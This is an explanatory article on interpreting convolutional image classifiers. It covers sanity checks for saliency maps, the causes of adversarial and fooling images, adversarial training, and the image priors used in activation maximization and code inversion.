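The filters that respond to a patch average out to a scaled copy of it. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters and patches of roughly equal norm, guided backpropagation approximately returns the whole image, whichever class the researcher chooses. Backpropagation returns noise, and so does a deconvnet without max pooling. Max pooling changes the deconvnet's result because the largest response in a neighbourhood is usually positive, so the switches exclude most of the filters that did not respond. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

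Convolution helps because small filters have few weights to average over. About a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A network of 70,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel, produced a worse copy of a 64 × 64 image than a convolutional network with 64 filters produced of a larger one.

Trained networks recover only part of the image because their filters ignore some patches. First-layer filters, for example, ignore patches without edges, and later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Each additional group of trained convolutional layers made the picture more selective, but adding the trained fully connected layers, which compute the final classification, made almost no difference. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda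 imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed greatly, while the other two pictures stayed nearly the same.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned a similar idea into a general test. If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the picture. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the class logits to the first layer, and compared the new picture with the original after each stage. The gradient changed, but the guided backpropagation picture stayed the same however much of the network they randomized.

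A second test used networks trained to memorize images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Their gradients differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation pictures also changed, but they still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

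Adebayo and colleagues included an edge detector in their comparison, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network. Its output looked very similar to that of guided backpropagation. They warned of confirmation bias, since a viewer who sees the outline of a bird and the label "bird" tends to connect the two. They also tested a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of bones, and guided backpropagation produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the one it produced for a network with random weights.

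Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) corrected this finding in *When Explanations Lie*. The pictures changed when they randomized the early layers, and they confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the pictures identical. Their result agrees with that of Nie and colleagues, whose random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph while the trained one left out much of the background. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison, which involved random weights in every layer.

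Sixt and colleagues confirmed the result for the later layers by testing VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50 on 200 photographs. The pictures produced by guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and several related methods did not depend on the weights of later layers, and they were almost the same for the correct class and for a random one. The pictures therefore depend on the features in the early and middle layers, but they can't show why the network chose one class over another.

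These experiments mostly traced back class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced back single activations in convolutional layers. Their projections may still have the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite 2016 work by Mahendran and Vedaldi showing that some methods of this family also distinguish poorly between neurons.

### Replies and current standing

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the randomization test because its outcome depends on the images. When a photograph contains a single object, almost any method will outline it, whether or not the network has trained weights. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Backpropagation and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different pictures for a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation thus passed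 the test on these tasks, and the test gave no reason to prefer ordinary backpropagation.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different defence. They extend the recovery theorem to several related methods and to a broader class of random weights, and conclude that people have misread the pictures. In their view, the picture as a whole shows which information from the photograph the network still uses, and the brightness of a single pixel doesn't measure that pixel's importance. For example, branches and leaves behind a bird disappear because they fail to activate neurons in the higher layers.

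On this account, random weights leave the picture intact because the active filters still average out to a copy of the input. Other kinds of damage should then destroy the picture. Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero, and much of the picture's content disappeared. So the methods react to some changes in the later layers. But defending them this way means giving up the original claim that the pictures identify the pixels responsible for a particular decision.

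The critics' view has largely prevailed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks because it modifies the backpropagation rules. The randomization test has also become standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the pictures from a new kind of image classifier and reports that they change considerably as the weights become random.

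### Other inputs

Like a saliency map, even a perfectly faithful projection describes a unit's response to only one photograph, because the switches and the open ReLUs depend on that photograph. Zeiler and Fergus reduced this problem by showing nine projections per channel, which can reveal several kinds of pattern. But all nine came from photographs in the ImageNet validation set, so they can't show how the channel would respond to something absent from those photographs, or whether part of the pattern alone would be enough to activate it.

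The method also does not measure how strongly the projection itself activates the unit, as activation maximization does at every step. To find out, the researcher has to feed the projection back into the network. Zheng and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation pictures and compared the evidence for the network's decision before and after. For some photographs, the picture alone preserved the decision. For others, the decision changed substantially, and the network's original answers were more often wrong in this group.

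## Why unconstrained optimization produces noise

Without an image prior, activation maximization on a large classifier almost always finds an image that excites the unit, but the image is usually unrecognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes such images as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns, and copies of a common motif that don't form an object. According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size doesn't remove the noise. A long search also tends to bring out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns dominate.

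Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that an image can strongly activate a class without being recognizable. They ran gradient ascent on the class probabilities of a version of AlexNet, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little random noise, and stopped when the probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. On 50,000 validation photographs, the same network's median confidence in its top class was only 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it classified correctly. Penalizing the image's norm made the images more recognizable but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. After adding stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%.

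A full explanation would have to cover why unrecognizable images with high activations exist, why gradient ascent finds them instead of recognizable ones, and why they contain so much fine detail. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most address only part of the problem.

### The size of the image space

A classifier is trained only on photographs, which occupy a tiny part of image space, so training does little to determine how it responds elsewhere.

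Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the problems begin very close to the photographs themselves. For a photograph $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier $f$ choose that class:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

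The last condition keeps every pixel value between its minimum of 0 and its maximum of 1. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the published examples, which were randomly chosen, an ostrich. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" named such images adversarial examples.

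Random changes did much less damage than adversarial ones. One small network trained on handwritten digits misclassified every image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058, but only 5% of the images after random noise about five times as large. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" of very low probability scattered densely through the space of possible images, like rational numbers on the number line. A test image would almost never fall into a pocket, but one would always be nearby. They said they did not know how common adversarial examples were.

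They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's layers could magnify a change in its input. The limit was 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, and the product of the limits for all eight layers with weights is about 790,000. These limits don't rule out extreme sensitivity, but they don't prove that any change grows that much.

Nguyen and colleagues then showed that a classifier can be highly confident about images unlike any photograph. They found most of these "fooling images" without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image so far for each class, altered copies at random and retained any copy that scored higher. When each pixel could change independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, but 45 classes had an image that AlexNet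 classified with at least 99% confidence. In another version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence for these images was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, slightly higher than for correctly classified photographs.

Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier only has to separate the classes from each other, so it divides up the entire space of images. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be much larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. Moving deeper into that region, away from the boundaries with other classes, can raise the classifier's confidence without making the image look more like a starfish.

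In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported results consistent with this hypothesis on smaller datasets. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned a probability above one half to some digit.

Retraining did not reliably help. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the digit network's training data as an extra class, but the algorithm still found new ones after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had partly learned to recognize the style of the evolved images. It assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator to the extra class.

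The size of the space explains why a search without a prior is unlikely to end at a photograph, but it doesn't explain what the search finds instead. With the same classifier, varying pixels independently produced static, using the coordinate network produced clean geometric patterns, and gradient ascent produced a third kind of image. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the geometric structure to the search procedure. The high frequencies that gradient ascent produces need a further explanation.

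### Many small changes at once

Different networks give some fooling images the same label, which suggests that these images are not just accidents of one network's weights. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of AlexNet from different random weights, the two copies agreed on the top label, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 64% of the evolved images. Even AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on about a fifth of the images.

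Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a cause that different networks could share and that already applies to a single linear unit. Suppose the unit has weights $w$ and each of its $n$ inputs may change by at most $\epsilon$. The most effective change moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The activation then grows by

$$w \cdot \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w) = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

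where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour image and weights of average size 0.01, moving each input by 0.01 adds about 15 to the activation. The same change to a greyscale digit of 28 × 28 pixels adds only 0.08.

The direction of the change matters as much as the number of inputs. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions would cancel. For weights of equal size, the activation would typically change by about 0.04. This is why random noise is much less harmful than an adversarial change of the same size.

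Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear, partly because researchers prefer components such as ReLUs that keep networks easy to train. To test this, they computed the gradient at an image, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by a fixed amount in that direction. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph. On handwritten digits, a larger step of 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

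As the input moved further in the same direction, the network still assigned it to the wrong class over a wide range of distances. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets, which makes it less surprising that different networks share them.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The most effective change to the input of a linear classifier is the pattern of signs of its weights. Displayed as an image, this pattern has no recognizable connection with 3s or 7s, yet adding it to the digits at a strength of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern comes directly from the weights, without a search that could stop at a poor local maximum, so the example shows that an accurate classifier can have an unreadable preferred image.

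Gradient ascent on a deep network accumulates small effects in the same way. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the gradient is generally nonzero even at pixels outside the main object, so these pixels also change, forming some pattern that slightly increases the activation.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption of linearity. It examined the straight line from an input to its adversarial example and found that the two lay in different linear regions of the network, with significantly more nonlinearity along that line than in random directions. This rules out a strictly linear account but not an approximately linear one, because a line can cross many boundaries between linear regions while the network's gradient changes only slightly at each.

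A bigger weakness for visualization is that the formula applies to any weights. If a unit's weights formed a smooth picture of a face, the most effective change to the image would also be smooth. Linearity in a high-dimensional space therefore explains why faint patterns can produce high activations, but not why the patterns are so fine.

### Weights that compensate for faint detail

Yosinski and colleagues offered an explanation for the high frequencies. Filters for fine detail usually respond weakly to photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. They averaged the activations of first-layer edge filters in four separately trained networks over the ImageNet validation photographs. The five filters with the lowest frequencies had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest.

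A second-layer unit may need information from both kinds of filter. For both to influence its activation similarly, the weights on the high-frequency filters would have to be about 17 times as large as those on the low-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the gradient at the pixels would contain about 17 times as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one.

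The effect on the activation would be even larger, because the change to the image passes through the same weights again in the forward pass. If the filters were otherwise alike, the fine pattern would contribute roughly 17 × 17, or almost 300, times as much to the increase in activation as the coarse one. Such weights would be sensible for photographs, in which fine patterns are faint, but plain gradient ascent does nothing to keep them faint.

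Yosinski and colleagues called this explanation "tentative". It assumes that a filter's average activation represents the distribution of its activations, which they said had held in their observations but needed more study. They reported the activations but not the second-layer weights, so the larger weights remain an inference. In higher layers, they instead found that most channels had similar averages and a few were unusually active or inactive. They thought this might have a subtler effect, making rare features appear too often in the synthesized images.

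### Strides and pooling

The layout of the network can also introduce fine patterns, whatever the photographs contain. A convolution with a stride may use some pixels more often than others. Imagine a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2. The filter covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs and the rest to one. If all the filter's weights are 1 and all three outputs matter equally, the gradient for the row is

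$$(1, \; 1, \; 2, \; 1, \; 2, \; 1, \; 1)$$

Away from the ends, the number of times the filter uses each input alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the gradient forms a repeating grid of 1s, 2s and 4s. AlexNet's first layer, with filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, uses each interior pixel four, six or nine times.

Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because only one position in each neighbourhood receives it. *Feature Visualization* shows that each strided convolution or pooling layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the size of the gradient, and describes this as an important part of the explanation for the noise.

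A pixel that contributes to two outputs can have more influence on the activation than its neighbour, so changing it excites the unit efficiently. In the example, the same pixels have more influence at every step, so a checkerboard builds up in the image even though the calculation is correct.

However, the trained weights can strengthen or cancel the pattern. With weights of (1, 2, 1) instead of (1, 1, 1), pixel 3 receives 1 from each of its two outputs and pixel 4 receives 2 from its single output, so the interior of the gradient is even. A filter whose width is a multiple of its stride covers all interior pixels equally often. The strength of the effect therefore has to be measured in each network, and *Feature Visualization* states that the cause of the high-frequency patterns is not fully understood.

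### Patterns that help to classify photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that networks are sensitive to imperceptible patterns because those patterns help classify photographs.

Their definitions use two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

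$$\mathbb{E}[\, y \, f(x) \,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, \inf_{\delta} \, y \, f(x + \delta) \Bigr] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but a small change could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. They changed each image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images and labels had little to learn from except the imperceptible changes.

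The new network nevertheless classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, it reached 87.9%. Networks trained on the original images and labels reached 95.3% and 96.6%.

In a harder version, the original class determined the new label, so that all dogs might be labeled cats. Accuracy fell, but only to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The visible objects can't explain this result, because a network that learned from them would have called normal dogs cats.

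Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify normal images. They also mention an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels could come from robust features.

Other researchers questioned what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, highly predictive parts of things that people also recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the noise in a synthesized image might contain fragments of meaningful features rather than patterns that only networks can recognize. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for usefulness. If non-robust features were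 as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just score well on one classification task.

A simplified model in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues also supports part of Yosinski's argument about weights. In this model, the images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best linear classifier has the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers. The first has a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the class, and a variance of 100. The second has a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1. Both separate the classes equally well, but the weights are

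$$\left(\tfrac{10}{100}, \; \tfrac{1}{1}\right) = (0.1, \; 1)$$

Gradient ascent would therefore change the second number ten times as much as the first, although typical members of the two classes differ ten times as much in the first number as in the second. High frequencies in photographs are like the second number because they vary little. If they also carry information about the class, a good classifier should be very sensitive to them.

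### Networks trained to resist small changes

If sensitivity to faint patterns causes the noise, removing that sensitivity should produce clearer images. Adversarial training attempts to do this by minimizing the loss $L$ for the worst small change to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Bigr]$$

Each step of adversarial training first searches for the change $\delta$ to the image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to classify the changed image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that a digit-classification network trained on adversarial examples had more localized and interpretable weights.

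In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They maximized individual units in the layer before the class logits, starting from noise or random photographs and using no image prior. For the standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. For the adversarially trained network, each unit produced a recognizable feature that stayed the same across starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that most strongly activated the unit.

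They also tried to alter one photograph so that it produced the same activations in that layer as an unrelated photograph. With the standard network, an almost invisible change was enough. With the adversarially trained network, they could not closely match the activations until they allowed changes far larger than those used in training, and the altered image then looked like the second photograph. Adversarial training had thus changed the network's responses well beyond the small region around each training image.

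*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same approach to generate pictures of whole classes. During training, the researchers allowed changes with a norm of up to 3, which is about two brightness levels per pixel value for an image of this size. They then took 60 gradient steps toward an ImageNet class and obtained recognizable, varied images.

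This search did include a weak prior. Each starting image was a sample from a Gaussian fitted to reduced copies of the class's training photographs, so it contained information about the class's typical colours and coarse layout. The search also had to stay within a fixed distance of the starting image.

It is also unclear from the published scores how realistic Santurkar and colleagues' images were. The images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259.0 compared with 233.1), which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently. But they scored much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 compared with 7.4, where lower is better), which measures how closely generated images match the statistics of real ones. The team explained that their images were essentially adversarial examples, which tend to get confident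 labels from other classifiers too.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. The network that produced the ImageNet pictures classified 45% of images correctly, compared with 57% for the version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled. Its clear images show what an adversarially trained network responds to, but the corresponding units in a standard network may respond to something else.

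### Which explanations the comparison supports

Engstrom and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, with the same number of inputs and the same ReLUs, strides and pooling. Neither the size of the image space nor the checkerboard in the gradient can therefore be enough to make the images unrecognizable, though both may still make the noise worse when the weights allow it.

Local linearity is consistent with the result. For a linear classifier with two classes, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training subtracts $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights from the score for the correct class. This penalty equals $\epsilon m n$, the amount by which an adversary can change the activation. Adversarial training thus discourages the classifier from spreading many small weights over the image unless they improve classification enough to offset the penalty. This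 reduces the combined effect of the inputs without changing their number.

The comparison best supports the explanations based on what the weights have learned, namely large weights on faint detail and non-robust features. It can't distinguish between these two, because adversarial training should weaken both. In the Gaussian model, the two are the same, and adversarial training acts roughly as if it added an equal amount to every variance. Adding 100 to both variances in the earlier example changes the weights from (0.1, 1) to about (0.05, 0.01), so gradient ascent now mainly changes the first number, where the classes differ most. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in this model, adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class to the other.

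It is still unclear why this produces recognizable pictures in deep networks. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images using a classifier, found that even mild adversarial training gives the classifier's gradients more structure. It cites two conjectures from earlier work, that the training may teach the network more high-level features or that it may keep the gradients closer to the directions in which natural images vary. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) constrained the network directly by making it 1-Lipschitz, which means the output can never change by more than the input does. The bounds for AlexNet allowed the output to change by hundreds of thousands of times as much as the input. Fel found that robustness, especially in 1-Lipschitz networks, is linked to explanations that agree with human reasoning.

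More recent work suggests that the noise may have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The distinction applies to altered photographs, so it doesn't establish how much each contributes to the noise in a synthesized image. A variant of the experiment with wrong labels could test this by training a new network on the noise that excites another network's class logits. If the new network learned to classify photographs, the noise would have to contain useful features. If it learned nothing, blind spots would be the more likely explanation.

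Whether the noise reflects features that the network uses on photographs matters for judging the penalties and filters that researchers use to suppress it. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating that activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. If so, an image prior removes a distraction. But if some of the patterns are faint versions of features that the network uses on photographs, the prior hides part of what the unit responds to, as Ilyas and colleagues warned. Engstrom and colleagues raised the related objection that once a prior has shaped the picture, it is hard to tell which parts come from the network.

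## Penalties and filters compared side by side

An image prior should suppress noise without erasing fine detail that the unit detects. In 2014 and 2015, researchers designed several priors by hand and compared them, mostly by looking at the resulting images. Some of the earliest measurements come from a closely related task in which the search has a known target, so researchers can calculate its error.

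### Reconstructing a photograph from its code

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a set of activations, the layer's code for that photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover the photograph from the code alone. They started from random noise and searched for the image $x$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + R(x)$$

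where $\Phi_0$ is the photograph's code, $\Phi(x)$ is the code of the current image and $R$ is the image prior. The loop is the same as in activation maximization, but it tries to match all the activations in a layer instead of raising one of them. Unlike the deconvnet, it doesn't use max-pooling switches or any other record from the layers in between.

Code inversion has the same problem as activation maximization. With a very weak prior, the search still matched the codes accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

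### Limiting the range of pixel values

The first part of Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior keeps pixel values within bounds. Simonyan's L2 penalty does this by adding up the squares of the pixel values, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi added up their sixth powers. Under the L2 penalty, a pixel half as strong as a typical one adds a quarter as much to the total, and one twice as strong adds four times as much. With the sixth power, these factors become 1/64 and 64, so ordinary contrast is barely penalized while extreme values are penalized heavily.

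An extended version of the work, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), added a hard limit at twice the typical strength. The limit didn't work well alone because many pixels ended up at the maximum.

### Penalizing differences between neighbours

A penalty on individual pixel values ignores how the pixels are arranged. The rows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) contain the same values, so they have the same L2 norm, √2, and the same sum of sixth powers. But the first row has the finest possible stripes and the second has a single edge, so the squared differences between neighbours add up to 3 in the first and 1 in the second.

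Total variation, the second part of the prior, is based on these differences. For an image with pixel values $x_{i,j}$, it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Bigl( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Bigr)^{\beta/2}$$

The standard form of total variation has β = 1. In a single row of pixels, it adds up the absolute differences between neighbors, so the sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) and the gradual ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) both have a penalty of 1. With β = 2, the differences are squared, so the edge still has a penalty of 1 but the ramp has a penalty of only ⅓, and blurring edges therefore lowers the penalty.

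Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Pooling makes the network sample its input sparsely, and the spikes appeared at the sampled positions. With β = 1, the penalty on a bright patch depends on its brightness and the length of its outline, so a high value at one position incurs the smallest penalty when the patch is tiny. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the images look washed out. Values of β below 1 match the statistics of photographs better, but they make the spikes worse. The researchers accepted the loss of sharpness and used β = 2.

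With β = 2, the penalty on a wave of frequency $f$ running along the rows equals the wave's power multiplied by $4\sin^2(\pi f)$, which is nearly proportional to $f^2$ except at the highest frequencies. A wave of 0.5 cycles per pixel, the finest possible, is penalized about 41 times as heavily as one of 0.05 cycles per pixel with the same power. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that images are random patterns whose power falls as $1/f^2$. This prior roughly matches the spectrum of photographs but gives no preference to outlines or objects.

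### How much smoothing to use

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from every layer of AlexNet, using three strengths of the smoothness penalty. They measured the distance between the code of the reconstruction and the code of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of different photographs:

| Layer | Weak penalty | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
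|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Class logits | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Strong smoothing badly damaged reconstructions from the first layer, whose code contains fine detail, but had much less effect on those from the logits. The researchers chose the weak penalty for the early layers, the medium one for the middle layers and the strong one for the late layers. For the logits, the strong penalty produced a more readable picture but a larger error. The researchers said they preferred to judge partly by eye because the method should produce visually meaningful images.

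In the extended version, Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people unfamiliar with this research to compare reconstructions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one. The reconstructions came from four layers of AlexNet and 25 photographs. Each person saw two versions at a time and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Using at least a weak prior helped in every layer, and a strong prior helped greatly in the deepest ones.

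The strength also affected whether AlexNet assigned a reconstruction to the same class as the original photograph. With suitable strengths, the classes matched more than 80% of the time for most layers. This is evidence that the readable images preserved much of the information the classifier used, although it doesn't show that they preserved everything in the code.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn codes back into photographs. Training minimized the squared pixel error, so the network learned to produce roughly the average of all natural images that share a code. Its pictures from the higher layers were blurry, but they showed the original colours and the approximate positions of objects, even when the code consisted only of the class logits. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures were sharper but lost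 both colour and position.

The positions are stronger evidence than the colours that the penalized search had missed information in the code. Dosovitskiy and Brox's method had learned which colours were likely, so it coloured grass and sky correctly even when it worked from features computed on greyscale photographs. Still, the comparison shows that a layer may retain information that is missing from a reconstruction made with a hand-written prior.

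### The same penalties without a target

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used their penalties for activation maximization. Activations vary greatly in size between networks, which makes them hard to balance against a penalty. The researchers therefore divided each unit's activation by the highest value it reached on the ImageNet validation photographs, and by the area of the image region that affects the unit. This let them use the same settings for three networks. They also shifted the image randomly at each step, a technique called jitter, taken from the DeepDream work.

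The resulting class images, such as those for "goose" and "cheeseburger", showed easily recognizable parts of the object or several copies of it, but the pieces were scrambled. Mahendran and Vedaldi displayed the first few channels of each convolutional layer to avoid hand-picking. Some patterns suggested objects or parts, but most had no clear meaning.

Activation maximization has no original photograph to compare its images with, so researchers can't measure an error. They can't use the activation to measure quality either, because unrecognizable images can have very high activations. This is the main reason researchers chose their settings by eye.

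### Altering the image after every step

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with a direct alteration of the image. Each step follows the gradient and then applies an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more acceptable:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left( x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} \right)$$

where η is the step size. They tried four operations.

L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by $1 - \theta$, where θ is a small number. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. If the gradient were a constant $g$, the image would stop growing when the decay removed as much as each step added:

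$$x = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \, \eta \, g$$

With θ = 0.01, the image would settle at 99 times the size of one step. With θ = 0.3, it would settle at only 2.3 times, and most of the image would come from the last few gradients. Halving the step size η also halves the magnitude of the final image. Nguyen and colleagues lowered the step size in their study of fooling images to strengthen the effect of decay and blurring. The same θ can therefore act as a much stronger prior in one experiment than in another.

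Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It is slower to compute than the other operations, so Yosinski and colleagues allowed it to run only once every few steps.

The other two operations set some pixels to zero, which represents the average colour of the training images. This keeps the search from filling the area around the main object with faint patterns. The simpler operation zeroes the pixels with the smallest norm across red, green and blue. Its threshold is a percentile, so a setting of 20 zeroes the faintest fifth of the pixels.

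The second version clears the pixels that contribute least to the activation. The exact way to measure a pixel's contribution is to set it to zero and run the network again, but a 227 × 227 image would need 51,529 runs. Yosinski and colleagues instead treated the network as linear near the current image and estimated the contribution of pixel $j$ as

$$\left| \sum_{c} x_{j,c} \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{j,c}} \right|$$

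where $c$ runs over the three colours. One backward pass gives the estimate for every pixel.

Clipping by norm and clipping by contribution can remove different pixels. Suppose a linear unit has weights (0.1, 4) and two greyscale pixels have values (8, 1), so their contributions are 0.8 and 4. Clipping by norm removes the second pixel because it is fainter, although it accounts for most of the activation, while clipping by contribution removes the first. Both methods may also stop faint regions from developing, since a cleared pixel gets only one gradient step before the threshold is applied again.

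Nguyen and colleagues, including Yosinski, had already used some of these operations: decay, a very slight blur and the removal of the faintest fifth of the pixels.

### Blur as a frequency filter

A blur of width σ pixels (the standard deviation of the Gaussian) multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by

$$G(f) = e^{-2\pi^2 \sigma^2 f^2}$$

At a width of 1 pixel, the blur keeps about 95% of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels (0.05 cycles per pixel) but under 1% of one that repeats every 2 pixels (0.5 cycles per pixel). L2 decay shrinks all frequencies by the same factor.

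Repeating the blur makes the difference much larger. Suppose every gradient step adds equal amounts of both waves and a blur follows each step. The coarse wave grows to about 20 times a single step's contribution, while the fine wave stays at 0.7% of that contribution. The resulting ratio of about 2,700 to 1 would easily outweigh the factor of 17 in Yosinski's account of the noise.

*Feature Visualization* describes blurring as equivalent to an L2 penalty that is scaled according to the frequency of each wave. Its strength is adjustable. In the software library Lucent, for example, a blurring penalty of strength $k$ has the same effect as this update:

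$$x \leftarrow (1-k)\,x + k\,\mathrm{blur}(x)$$

With $k = 0.1$ and a width of 1 pixel, the fine wave keeps 90% of its strength at each step and the coarse wave keeps 99.5%.

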